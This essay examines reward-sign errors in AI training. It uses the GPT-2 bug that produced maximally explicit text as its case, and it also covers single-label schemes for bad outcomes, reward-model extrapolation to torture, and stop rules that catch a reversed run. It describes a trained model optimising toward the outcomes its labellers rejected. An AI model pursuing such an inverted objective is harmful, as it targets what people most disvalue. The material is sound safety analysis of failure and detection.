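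This works only if the worst response has a U of zero. Subtracting 0.5 from every U gives a harmful answer without a full stop a score of +0.5, the same as a safe answer with one. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the developer has to set it in some other way. Armstrong's function also protects only against a late error in the code, not against reversed labels in the data. A reward model trained on reversed labels gives the harmful answer a U of 1 after rescaling, and the system then writes the harmful answer whether it maximises or minimises.

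### One label for everything bad

To apply Yudkowsky's advice to systems that learn from labelled examples, the people who label outcomes could use a single "bad" label for death and everything worse. In effect, they would replace V with the larger of V and d, where d is the value of death. All outcomes worse than death would then have the same score, so a system with the reversed objective would have no reason to prefer the worst of them.

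Suppose 20% of the original GPT-2 model's continuations were bad in some way, and one in a thousand was explicit. If all the bad ones had the same score, a reversed model that wrote only bad continuations would keep them in their original proportions, so about one in 200 of its continuations would be explicit, rather than all of them.

By contrast, data about harm often rank degrees of harm, as the comparisons from Peking University and from Anthropic's red team do. Training on such data helps steer a model away from the worst behaviour, but after a sign error it would steer the model toward that behaviour just as effectively.

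Outcomes with the same label can also get different costs, because a classifier trained with the loss −log σ(C) on bad outcomes gives higher costs to those it classifies as bad with more confidence. A cost of 0.4 corresponds to 60% confidence that an outcome is bad, and a cost of 6.9 to 99.9%. If the worst outcomes are also the most obviously bad, they get the highest costs, and the reversed objective can still lead to them. The developer could prevent this by capping the cost. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a simple error might still lead such a system to the true V.

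An objective learned only from harm judgements is also more dangerous to reverse than one that counts only enjoyment. If a system counted only suffering, as a negative utilitarian would, the reversed system would try to create as much suffering as possible. If it counted only enjoyment, an empty world could satisfy the reversed system, because a world without enjoyment would get the lowest possible score under the original objective.

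Treating all bad outcomes alike also causes problems when nothing has gone wrong. A commenter on Arbital points out that a system with only one label for them can't choose the lesser evil, so it would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse. The commenter adds that it would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begs to die, and that the size of the problem depends on how often such choices arise.

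Training a chat model involves milder choices of this kind whenever both responses in a pair are unsafe. OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a penalty that depends on the severity of a violation, which would be impossible if all violations had the same label. A compromise would be to grade ordinary harms by severity and give a single label to only the most extreme ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky proposes.

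Another commenter doubts that a system can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. The commenter argues that you can only tell whether someone values eating a cheeseburger by comparing it with not eating one, or whether they value being free of pain by comparing it with being in pain. The commenter asks whether the learner should avoid producing information about what people disvalue, or produce it but not store it, or whether the problem is still open.

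Leaving extreme examples out of the preference data would not prevent a reward model from scoring extreme outcomes, since reward models extrapolate. Suppose people compare only everyday discomforts, such as headaches and stubbed toes, and a simple reward model learns that each unit of pain subtracts two points. The formula then gives torture a lower score than anything in the data, even though no annotator mentioned it. To avoid this, the designers would have to stop the score from falling below some level and decide what that level is.

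### Would anyone notice?

In an online debate about whether the GPT-2 bug made such catastrophes more likely, several people thought it hardly did, mainly because such a gross error would be obvious. A system that learns from scratch to do the opposite of what its designers want would behave badly long before it became dangerous, and they would switch it off. Two participants estimated the risk without data. One put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. The other first guessed about 1 in 3,000, then lowered that tenfold.

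The fault was obvious to anyone who read the model's output, but nobody acted on it until training was over, and OpenAI then discarded the model. The company suggested a remedy based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production. A similar device would let any labeller stop a training run. This assumes that labellers see the model's output during training, as they did in OpenAI's runs with continuous labelling.

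A program could also stop the run without waiting for someone to complain. In those runs, workers regularly compared two continuations by the model in training with two by the original model, and their answers came back in about 30 minutes. If the two models were equally good, the original would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 comparisons in a row. A reversed model that wrote only explicit text would lose nearly every comparison, so a rule that stopped training after 20 straight losses would have caught the bug while the team was asleep.

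The early-warning argument is weaker for a system that is already capable when it receives its objective. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure accepted that a sign error could be dangerous if programmers inserted a goal into a system that already understood the world, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Others worried more about errors after release, such as a faulty update or corrupted memory, when the designers may no longer be checking for a reversed sign. Learned rewards are an intermediate case. GPT-2 could already write fluent English before OpenAI gave it a reward, so it needed little further training to produce fluent text of the wrong kind.

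Some participants made a different objection. They argued that a sign error leads to the worst outcome only if the system has an accurate description of human values and is good at pursuing its objective. If either condition fails, reversing the sign produces nonsense or an ordinary disaster.

The GPT-2 case partly contradicts this. The model was far from perfect, and its reward model had learned from a few thousand choices by workers who often disagreed, yet it reliably produced the kind of text they had been told to reject. Without a working KL penalty, it would have written gibberish. A rough description of what people dislike was enough to produce text they disliked intensely, but finding the worst possible outcome would take a far more accurate description. The objection is therefore most reassuring while learned rewards are crude, and it weakens as developers get better at teaching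 systems what people value.
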